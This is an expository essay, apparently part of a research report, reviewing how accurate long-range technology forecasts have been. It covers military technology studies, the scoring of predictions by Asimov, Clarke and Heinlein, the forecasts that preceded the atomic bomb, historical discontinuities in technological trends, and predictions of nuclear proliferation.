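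Neither Mullins's nor Albright's results show how well historical analogies work, because Mullins had no category for them and Albright sorted forecasts by field rather than by method. For evidence on this, forecasters still have to rely on small experiments such as Green and Armstrong's, which covered eight conflicts.

### How the scoring rule changes the answer

The most encouraging figure is an average accuracy score of 0.76 out of 1 for 81 forecasts, made in the 1990s, about ground warfare in 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018) collected the forecasts for *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* from sources that included a think-tank report, a magazine article, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged them, with at least four assessing each forecast, and gave partial credit where a forecast was partly right. Where the judges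 disagreed, Kott and Perconti gave more weight to those who knew the field best.

By two more generous measures, they found that 81% of the forecasts were at least half right and that 89% pointed to a direction of research that had advanced and was still attracting money. The 89% figure is hardly a measure of accuracy, since a forecast of household fusion reactors might pass as long as laboratories kept making progress on them. In a 2025 note for NATO's staff college, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti summarised the result as "76% or better".

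Fye and colleagues, by contrast, found a success rate of about 38% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% beyond that, as Kott and Perconti report. Most of the gap between that 14% and the military study's 76% probably comes from the scoring. The military study counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed by 2020, however early it arrived, in any developed country, as a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Suppose a forecast made in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020, and the weapon appeared in 2005. The Army's judges would call that a success. Under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, the weapon had to appear within seven and a half years of 2020, which is 30% of the 25-year horizon, so the same forecast fails.

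The military forecasts may also have been easier. Some described modest steps from existing equipment, such as a drone carrying a laser to mark targets. A few were predictions that something would not happen. The list includes both one author's claim that electromagnetic guns would not be available and another's that an aircraft would carry one. But Kott and Perconti scored cautious statements strictly, treating a claim that a weapon was possible if research went well as a prediction that it would exist.

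Differences in scoring rules don't fully explain why studies report different success rates. Mullins used the same 30% rule as Fye and colleagues, yet 37% of the technology forecasts in the sample succeeded, though all were made at least ten years ahead. Accuracy also didn't fall over longer periods in Mullins's data. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty, and 36% beyond twenty. One reason may be that the rule allows more error on longer forecasts, from three years either way on a ten-year forecast to nine on a thirty-year one. But the earlier study used the same rule, and accuracy did fall over longer periods there. The two samples came from different documents, and the choice of documents seems to affect the results at least as much as anything either study set out to measure.

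The best-supported finding across these studies is that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Albright found the same pattern using different judges, an older list of forecasts and a different scoring rule.

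### Three novelists and a dispute

In 1964 Isaac Asimov made predictions about 2014, and when that year came the press celebrated him for them. But he wrote a great deal about the future, and journalists quoted the parts that had come true. In 2022 Arb, a small research firm, went through as much as it could find of the non-fiction of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, about a third of the total, and scored every technology prediction it could extract. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work and chose these three because they were famous for their fiction, so their fame didn't depend on having been right.

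The table gives the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead. The last column is calculated from Arb's counts.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, counting the ambiguous as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, with a crewed expedition in preparation. But Asimov also expected cars to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke did about as well as Asimov, on less daring predictions. Heinlein did badly. He got only one right out of the 17 difficult predictions that Arb could settle. Karnofsky admits that there is no benchmark for a good score,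 and that the verdict of "fine" comes from reading the predictions and judging how hard they were.

Other people have judged futurists much more harshly. One critic took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, read their predictions literally, and scored those who had made enough clear ones. The most accurate got 10% right, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. An associate of Kurzweil's had credited him with 86%, citing the same list of predictions the critic used.

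Karnofsky and the critic disagree partly because they are judging different people. The critic accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still come out well ahead of the others under stricter marking. The critic also objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of the percentages instead of counting them as misses. As the table shows, counting both near misses and ambiguous cases as failures lowers the scores by four to nine points, which is not enough to change the verdict from "fine" to "hopeless".

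They also disagree about what counts as a prediction. In its scoring sheet for Clarke, Arb marked a 1986 remark that people should start worrying about the values of military robots as correct, although a judge noted that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". The critic would have excluded such remarks, along with statements that something "may well" happen. Vagueness didn't always help Clarke, though. Arb also treated a passing joke about teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers" as a forecast of flying cars and marked it wrong.

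The critic has the stronger case on Kurzweil. Volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, and Karnofsky reports that "false" and "weakly false" ratings outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" ones by almost three to one. He still places Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine". That ratio counts individual votes, and some predictions got more votes than others because volunteers could skip any of them. When the critic averaged the votes on each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 came out closest to "true".

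Karnofsky wanted to defend long-range forecasts about AI. He argued that if novelists guessing off the cuff were right nearly half the time, people who spend thousands of hours on such forecasts deserve a hearing. That is reasonable, but none of these studies shows that more effort makes long-range forecasts more accurate. RAND's 1964 report was a serious exercise, and 16% of its forecasts succeeded, although they had to get the year roughly right to count.

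Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, later tried to repeat part of the scoring with language models. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same newspaper article by Asimov, depending on the run, and an accuracy percentage is imprecise when the number of predictions is uncertain. A more consistent model matched ten of Arb's predictions and gave seven of them the same score as Arb had, after Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's.

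### Why these studies teach so little

Muehlhauser tried to learn from past long-range forecasts but was mostly disappointed. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that happened depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A forecaster in 1967 predicted that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins's researchers found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

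Accuracy rates exclude forecasts that nobody can check, and there are often many of them. Mullins counted 152 successes among 435 checked forecasts, or 35%, but another 326 usable forecasts went unchecked. If all of those failed, the true rate would be 20%, and if all of them succeeded, it would be 63%. Neither extreme is likely, but nobody knows whether the checked forecasts were typical of the rest.

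Hardly any of the old forecasters stated probabilities, so a reader usually can't tell how well calibrated they were. Being right half the time is excellent calibration for someone who claimed 50% confidence and terrible for someone who claimed 90%. The lack of a baseline is just as serious, because anyone can get a high score by predicting easy things. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study that avoided this problem by having forecasters sort 18 possible developments in mental health care into nine that would happen and nine that would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts had proved right. Coin tosses would do that well only about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, though 18 forecasts in one field is a very small sample.

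Forecasters also had little reason to try hard because, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the original researchers nor their funders ever checked the accuracy of even the most prominent exercises. Different groups rarely answered the same questions, so readers can't tell whether one group or method was more accurate than another. Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems, but nearly all their published results at the time concerned events no more than five years away.

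All of these studies start with a list of predictions, so they don't penalize forecasters for missing a technology that later arrived. Even a study with none of the other faults would have this gap. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor improvements to the tank but missed the one invention that made tanks useless would score 100%. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their own work, and consider failing to foresee a weapon just as serious as predicting one that never comes.

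## How often does a technology break from its past trend, as the atomic bomb did?

The atomic bomb is the standard example of a technology that forecasters would have missed by extending past trends. But many people had thought of it, and scientists publicly debated atomic energy for forty years before the first explosion. Historians know a good deal about what these scientists expected.

### What scientists expected before 1945

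Soon after the discovery of radioactivity in 1896, physicists realised that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, traced forecasts about its use. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. In 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons estimated that radium held 2.5 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. But nobody knew how to release this energy at will, and guesses about when someone would find out varied widely. An American chemist wondered in 1900 whether radium would light bicycles. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought in 1922 that atomic energy was inevitable but might take a century, and two years later the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the moon.

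In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting of British scientists that hopes of power from atoms were "moonshine". Accounts differ on how strong his forecast was. In Badash and colleagues' version, he dismissed only the idea of using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal". A 1939 biography, quoted in the notes to the physicist Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), has him saying that people were "not likely ever" to control it to any commercial value.

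Rutherford was right about the means then available. Two colleagues at Cambridge had recently split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for single particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. Even if each proton carried just 20,000 electron volts, each split would require 2 trillion electron volts, more than 100,000 times the energy it released.

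According to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, the historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and played down atomic energy to delay it. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he said in a lecture that neutrons opened up "new possibilities". But at least some of his doubt seems to have been sincere, because years earlier he had privately told a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it should have happened long ago on a planet as old as ours.

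Other experts were divided. A news agency's story about the speech quoted three American scientists who sided with Rutherford, but also Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California and called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that charged particles looked hopeless, but everything would change if somebody found a neutron-triggered reaction that released more neutrons.

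Szilard, who had recently fled Germany, had already had the same idea after reading about Rutherford's speech. He recalled thinking, as he crossed a London street, that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He dated the moment to 12 September in one version of the story and early October in another, according to the BBC's *A Point of View*. The number of neutrons doubles at each step, so 81 doublings produce 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Because a chain reaction supplies its own projectiles, it avoids the problem with Cambridge's protons.

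Szilard, one of the few people to foresee the nuclear chain reaction, applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned the part that covered it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work. He suspected beryllium because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and he failed to raise £2,000 to test all 92 elements. On 21 December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, two chemists in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium, which physicists soon named fission. Szilard cancelled his letter five weeks after writing it.

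Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts, whereas the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts. A chain reaction also needs spare neutrons, and nobody had yet detected any when Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, a leading expert on neutrons, about the idea. By Szilard's account, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when pressed again put it at 10%. His doubt was reasonable, because, as he later said, a slightly higher or lower probability of releasing neutrons might have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. By April 1939, experiments in New York and Paris suggested that each fission released 2 or 3.5 neutrons (the correct figure is about 2.5). On 2 December 1942, Fermi's own team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

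A bomb still looked impractical in 1939. Slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought that separating enough of it would take "the entire efforts of a country". Then two refugee physicists in Birmingham calculated how much a bomb would need. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 cm through pure uranium-235 before causing a fission, and that a sphere could sustain a chain reaction if its radius was at least 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, its mass would be

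(4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams.

The correct figure is about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times the Frisch-Peierls estimate of 600 grams. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) traces the error to an overestimate of the fission cross section, which measures how readily neutrons cause fission. Doubling the cross section halves the distance a neutron travels, which halves the radius of the uranium needed and cuts its mass to an eighth. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) recounts that James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, realised that 600 grams was too low because an American laboratory had measured a much smaller cross section.

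This error did not change the main conclusion, because an aeroplane can carry a bomb containing 46 kilograms of uranium. But it did lead Frisch and Peierls to underestimate the work needed to separate the uranium. They expected 100,000 separating tubes to yield 100 grams a day, so 600 grams would take six days and 46 kilograms would take 460.

Frisch and Peierls's memorandum led Britain to set up the MAUD Committee in mid-1940, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026), and the committee's report influenced the American programme. They had also predicted that the blast would probably cover the centre of a big city. This was purely an inside view, since they had no earlier nuclear weapons to count and worked everything out from the mechanism. It is about as good a forecast as one could hope for with an unprecedented technology.

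### What these stories show about experts

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, both cite Rutherford and Fermi to warn against trusting experts who call a technology impossible or far off. They also cite Wilbur Wright, who said two years before he flew that flight was fifty years away. Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020) accepts much of their advice but argues that the stories are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

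Rutherford's remark provoked Szilard into looking for a way around it, so the timing is less of a coincidence than it sounds. Fermi's 10% may have been a good estimate, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The words "remote possibility" misled people more than the number did. Wright's forecast comes from a 1908 speech in which he recalled what he had told his brother in 1901. He may have embellished the remark later, or he may only have been venting his frustration when he made it.

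Aird's most important objection is that people probably chose these four cases because the forecasts were wrong, so the cases provide almost no evidence of how often experts are right. The same objection applies to any list of famous failures.

Some commenters on *Failures in technology forecasting* were not persuaded. One replied that a dismissal that inspires the discovery it rules out makes technology look less predictable, and Aird partly accepted this. Another pointed out that if experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, the public still can't learn from them whether something is close. A third argued that even hand-picked cases are informative when the pool is small. If the bomb and the aeroplane are two of the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of those technologies took almost everyone by surprise.

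Aird is right that nobody can get an error rate from these stories. But a few clear failures are enough to support Ord's practical advice not to bet lives on a confident dismissal. Fermi's 10% estimate supports the same advice, even if it was perfectly calibrated. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was in the room, said that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The anecdote is still popular in arguments about AI, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, now tells it with the 10% included.

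The longer history that Badash and colleagues assembled is better evidence than any single quotation. It shows that eminent physicists were divided throughout the 1930s. A minister who asked five of them in 1934, rather than only the most famous, would have come away justifiably unsure.

### A thousand years of explosives

The history of explosives up to 1930 gave no hint of the atomic bomb. Explosives are usually compared by relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to do the same job as one unit of weight of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this measure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 in 1945. The earlier rise amounts to one doubling every 500 years. At that rate, the roughly 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. If the earlier progress was linear instead, the same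 increase would have taken three million years.

The trend failed because all the earlier explosives were chemical. It recorded how well people had exploited the energy in the bonds between atoms, and the bomb used the energy inside the nucleus. Physicists could calculate the difference as soon as they knew the energy of a single fission:

- One fission releases 200 million electron volts, which is 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules.
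- A kilogram of uranium-235 contains 6.02 × 10²³ × 1,000/235 = 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms.
- Splitting all of them releases about 8.2 × 10¹³ joules.
- A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 × 10⁶ joules.

A kilogram of uranium-235 could in principle release as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT, a ratio of about 20 million by weight. Real bombs fell far short of this ratio because relative effectiveness is based on the weight of the whole device, and only part of the nuclear material splits before the explosion blows it apart. A bomb reaches a relative effectiveness of 4,500 when only about one part in 4,400 of its total weight splits.

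From early 1939, then, a physicist could see that a nuclear bomb, if anyone could build one, would be far beyond anything in the record. Parsons's figure for radium had pointed the same way twenty years earlier. But the energy ratio was an excellent guide only to the weapon's performance and not to its arrival, which is a separate one of the four targets of a forecast. In 1919 the ratio was as compatible with no bomb ever as with a bomb in 1945. The evidence about timing came with the discovery of the spare neutrons in the spring of 1939, six years before the first explosion.

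Whether the atomic bomb broke from the past trend in 1945 depends on the measure. Grace found that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power, though the estimates are very uncertain. The programme that built the first ones cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Destruction per dollar might therefore have shown no unusual change in 1945. Measured by what a single aeroplane could do to a city, though, the bomb represented thousands of years of progress at once. Forecasters need to choose the measure that matters for their decision before they ask whether the trend will hold.

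### Ten large jumps

Grace was reporting on a project in which AI Impacts, a research group, searched history for such breaks to judge whether AI might advance abruptly. The researchers took 37 technological trends (Grace's text sometimes says 38). For each new record, they extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many more years that trend would have taken to reach the same level. They called a gap of at least ten years a discontinuity, and a gap of more than a hundred years a large discontinuity. A discontinuity was robust if Grace judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

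Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are one example of a break from trend. The first one known, in 1911, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin. By 1986 the record had risen to around 30 kelvin, an average gain of about a third of a kelvin a year. The next year a new material reached more than 90 kelvin, a jump of about 60 kelvin that would have taken about 180 years at the earlier rate.

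Ten events caused large robust discontinuities.

| Event | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About five times any earlier ship's weight |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | Over a week to hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time to send a short message | Back to hours, after the first cable failed |
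| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | About 1 mile to 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Far beyond earlier spans |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 2 to 4,500 times TNT |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time for a weapon to go from Moscow to New York | 14 hours to 24 minutes |
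| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | About 30 K to over 90 K |

Another five events caused robust jumps equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. A further 48 broke from trends so noisy, short or uneven that the break was not clearly remarkable. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable, but would be surprised if better data added more than three events to the list of ten or removed more than three from it.

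The size of a break from trend can depend as much on the choice of curve as on the data. Against the usual straight line or exponential, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The steeper curve fit the past data better and makes the jump almost disappear, but it was a poor guide to the future because it predicted infinitely large ships.

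Fame is a poor guide to whether an invention broke a trend. The researchers found no abrupt drop in American syphilis deaths due to penicillin, partly because an earlier drug already worked about as well for patients who could tolerate it. American cotton production was growing just as fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin as after it. Two of the largest jumps came from largely impractical inventions. The steamship *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds, and the Paris Gun was accurate enough to hit only city-sized targets.

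This may be because a single feature is easier to push to an extreme than overall value. A rich enough customer can order a ship five times too big, but can't cut the price of shipping to a fifth just by spending more. Across the study, trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The three trends meant to measure overall value had none, but three is too few to prove much, and they were also the hardest to measure.

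Discontinuities also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Superconductors, for example, went on to reach about 125 kelvin by 1988. Grace checked this pattern only quickly, but if it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a discontinuity should expect more fast progress, not a return to the old trend.

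### Why some jumps were partly foreseeable

In a few cases, a sudden jump in one measure came from steady progress in another. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that record-breaking liners reached in 1909. If it could have flown the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to compete, and the first planes flew only hundreds of feet. Planes kept getting faster while their range increased, so the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, added sixteen years of speed improvements to the crossing record at once.

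The missile had to jump for an even simpler reason, which is that a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it can only go far if it goes fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a ball thrown at the best angle to land a distance *R* away travels over the ground at √(*gR*/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, or 2.6 million metres, this is about 3,600 metres a second, or 8,000 miles an hour. A slower missile would fall short, so the first one to cross the ocean had to be far faster than any aeroplane, unless aeroplanes had already become that fast.

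Grace concludes that someone watching rockets in the 1950s could plausibly have predicted the jump, because rockets were improving faster than planes and the required speed was easy to calculate. Grace makes this claim in hindsight, and it doesn't show that anyone predicted the jump. Forecasters can still usefully look for a rival technology that is improving quickly but doesn't yet meet some minimum requirement for the job, since the current record-holder's trend contains no information about such a rival.

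The atomic bomb had a threshold too, since a mass of uranium below the critical size doesn't explode. But no series of smaller nuclear explosions led up to it. Anyone could have plotted the improving speed and range of planes and rockets, but forecasters could have foreseen the bomb only by working through the physics.

### How common large jumps are

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it studied. The researchers had chosen trends that people suspected had jumped, then dropped those that looked unpromising after a little research, so the figure is not a base rate for technology in general. Grace treats it as an upper bound at best.

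Another forecaster tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each one, the forecaster judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the sample, were "big". The forecaster guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%.

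That guess has a little support. An AI Impacts researcher noted that the group had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. The forecaster had marked nearly all of those eight as big discontinuities. But the researcher pointed out that the list mixed broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it is more likely to include at least one jump, and the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

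Even if the count of four is exactly right, with a sample of 50 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. One person made all the judgments, largely from Wikipedia, and was already interested in finding discontinuities. Still, this estimate is a better starting point than either the 32% or a list of famous surprises. It suggests that roughly one technology in ten has a large break from its past trend at some point in its history.

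The chance of a big discontinuity in any given year is much smaller than the 10% lifetime chance. The big discontinuities took 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever came later. From this, the forecaster estimated a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will eventually have a big discontinuity, and therefore about 0.1% a year for one picked at random. AI Impacts also found an average of about 0.1% a year for its trends, although the agreement is partly luck, since the two figures come from different kinds of sample. For AI, the forecaster raised the lifetime chance from 10% to 30%, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment.

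### Smooth graphs and surprised people

One critic thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless for judging risk, because a historian with enough archives, hindsight and candidate measures can find a smooth curve behind nearly anything. Coronavirus cases rose smoothly, and so did many things in the Industrial Revolution. The critic proposed asking instead whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. The arrival of large European ships was sudden for the Aztecs, for example, even though shipyards in Europe had improved them step by step.

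The forecaster replied that the list of 50 had not explained surprises away like this. Radar, for example, got better over several versions during the Second World War, but still counted as a discontinuity because it improved so fast. It also took the Germans by surprise, and their submarines became much less effective.

The critic has a good point about consequences, since smooth progress in an enemy's laboratory doesn't help a government that learns of a weapon only when the enemy uses it. But the distinction between a smooth trend and a true break is still useful for forecasting, because only a smooth trend can be extrapolated. Someone who sees the trend can act on it, as a few people did with the early coronavirus figures.

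The atomic bomb broke from the past trend, but how much it surprised people depended mostly on what they had read and when. In the spring of 1939, American newspapers were reporting that uranium-235 might destroy New York. By mid-1940 American physicists had agreed to stop publishing such work, and the project that followed was so secret that Harry Truman learned of it only on becoming president in 1945. *The New York Times* therefore gave a careful reader better evidence of a coming bomb in 1939 than any newspaper did in 1944.

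## How well did people forecast the spread and use of nuclear technology?

Forecasters knew after August 1945 that an atomic bomb would work, so they asked who else would build one, whether anyone would use one in another war, how soon reactors would supply cheap electricity, and whether nuclear explosions could dig canals. They usually overestimated how much the technology would spread and be used, though by the 1980s some had become good at predicting which countries would build the bomb.

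### How many countries would build the bomb

Four countries had nuclear weapons when President Kennedy spoke to reporters on 21 March 1963. He predicted that without an agreement to end nuclear tests, there might be 10 such countries by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (summarized in *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening*). *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) gives the prediction as 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s and leaves out the condition about a test agreement. Both forecasts were much too high. Seven countries had nuclear weapons in 1975, and nine have them today. The 1975 count includes India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never admitted to its weapons.

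Other forecasts that Yusuf collected were wrong in the same direction, including a book by the British writer Leonard Beaton and a study by the National Planning Association, an American research group.

| Forecast | What it was | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 countries able to build a few bombs within five years | France and China had done so by 1965 |
| Defense Secretary McNamara, 1963 | Eight named countries might join within a decade | China and Israel did |
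| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, without a test ban | Seven |
| Beaton, 1966 | As many as 32 by 1995 | Seven by 1996 |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentive | Pakistan and South Africa built weapons |

Most of these forecasters assumed that a country able to build the bomb would build it. In March 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it could. His claim amounted to a base rate of 100% from a reference class of four countries, and it was wrong. Beaton and a co-author reported two years later that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had not done so.

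The National Planning Association sorted 26 countries into three groups by technical and industrial strength. Five countries have acquired nuclear weapons since France and kept them, but only two of these, China and India, were among the 26. The other three, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, were small or poor but badly wanted nuclear weapons.

McNamara's memorandum also contained better information than its list of eight. He rated China's desire for the bomb as high, Israel's and Egypt's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and the others' as low or unclear. A forecast limited to the countries rated above moderate would have been right about China and Israel and wrong only about Egypt. In November 1964, a month after China's first test, Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, urged American officials to take the inside view by studying the specific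 factors that affected each government's decision.

The American government underestimated some nuclear programs and overestimated others. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, its analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. In 1962 they thought China's first test might come several years after 1963, but it came in 1964. In 1957, however, they expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, and it had four.

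### Do nuclear weapons spread by default?

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, blames much of the pessimism on the word "proliferation". Biologists used it for cells multiplying by division, which involves no decision, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in April 1961. Pelopidas argues that people who think of weapons in this way come to expect their number to grow unless somebody intervenes, and forget that a government has to choose each new arsenal.

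The success rate for acquiring nuclear weapons is much lower when the countries that gave up are included. By the most pessimistic count Pelopidas could find, 39 states had ever engaged in nuclear activities that might have led to a weapon. Of these, 28 had abandoned their ambitions and only ten had succeeded, including South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them. The base rate of success is about 26% among the 39 states, or about 5% among the 192 members of the United Nations, compared with Healey's 100%.

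Pelopidas also doubts that one country's bomb reliably leads its neighbours to build their own. Egypt did the opposite of what a forecaster expecting such a chain reaction would have predicted. It started a weapons programme in the 1950s, when its conventional forces were much stronger than Israel's and few people knew of the Israeli programme, and gave it up around the beginning of the 1970s, after losing a war to Israel and learning much more about Israel's nuclear work.

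The word itself is probably less to blame, since Healey made his argument a year before Wohlstetter's article and American analysts were already overestimating the spread in 1957. The metaphor may have helped the assumption persist, which Pelopidas explains well by arguing that experts remembered the countries that unexpectedly built a bomb and forgot the larger number that unexpectedly did not.

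### The analysts who improved

Secret American estimates were often much better than the public warnings. Miller (2021) examined close to 200 judgments that US intelligence made about other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966, and found that nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct. The analysts' accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960, and was above 80% in 1961 and 1963, according to the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*.

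Their confident judgments also became more accurate. In 1957 and 1958 they made 14 judgments that Miller coded as certain, and 43% of them came true. From 1960 to 1966 they made 31 such judgments, and 94% came true.

These results are compatible with Yusuf's. Miller scored judgments about intentions, so a forecast that a government would pursue the bomb could be correct even if that government never built one. The estimates also distinguished between countries that could build a bomb and countries that wanted to. In 1960, for example, the analysts listed Italy, Norway, Switzerland and others as capable but uninterested. Readers who counted every listed country as a future nuclear power would have greatly overestimated how far the bomb would spread.

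Miller concludes that the analysts' estimates improved because they learned from their early failures, and has evidence against several other explanations. New spy satellites photographed sites in China, India and Israel, but the estimates that improved were mostly about Japan and American allies in Europe. The main treaties came after the improvement. The analysts didn't become vaguer either, since the share of judgments too vague to score was slightly lower in the 1960s.

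This is good evidence that forecasters can learn to judge intentions, but the 200 judgments provide less evidence than their number might suggest, because many concern the same countries. West Germany and Japan account for 20 each, and an analyst who once understood that West Germany preferred American protection could be right about it repeatedly. Most of the improvement happened between 1957 and 1960, which makes its cause hard to establish.

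### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

A warning can be self-defeating if people who believe it act to prevent the outcome. In 1965 President Johnson's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation reported that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". It expected that if India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would decide to do the same, followed by Germany and other European countries. It recommended a worldwide treaty, security assurances for India and Japan, and economic penalties strong enough to reverse a decision to build weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

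Later policies also seem to have worked. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* describes his doctoral research on why nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple did so afterwards. Miller credits a 1976 American policy that made military and economic support conditional on giving up the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan had both started programmes and then held off. Both were on the CIA's 1975 list, so that list may have been wrong largely because of the policy response.

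This defence works less well for the earlier forecasts. A policy launched in 1976 can't explain why there were only seven nuclear powers in 1975. Kennedy got part of the agreement he wanted, a treaty of August 1963 that banned all but underground tests. But American analysts concluded the next year that it posed no significant technical problem for a small weapons programme. Before any of these warnings, Canada had already declined to build a bomb.

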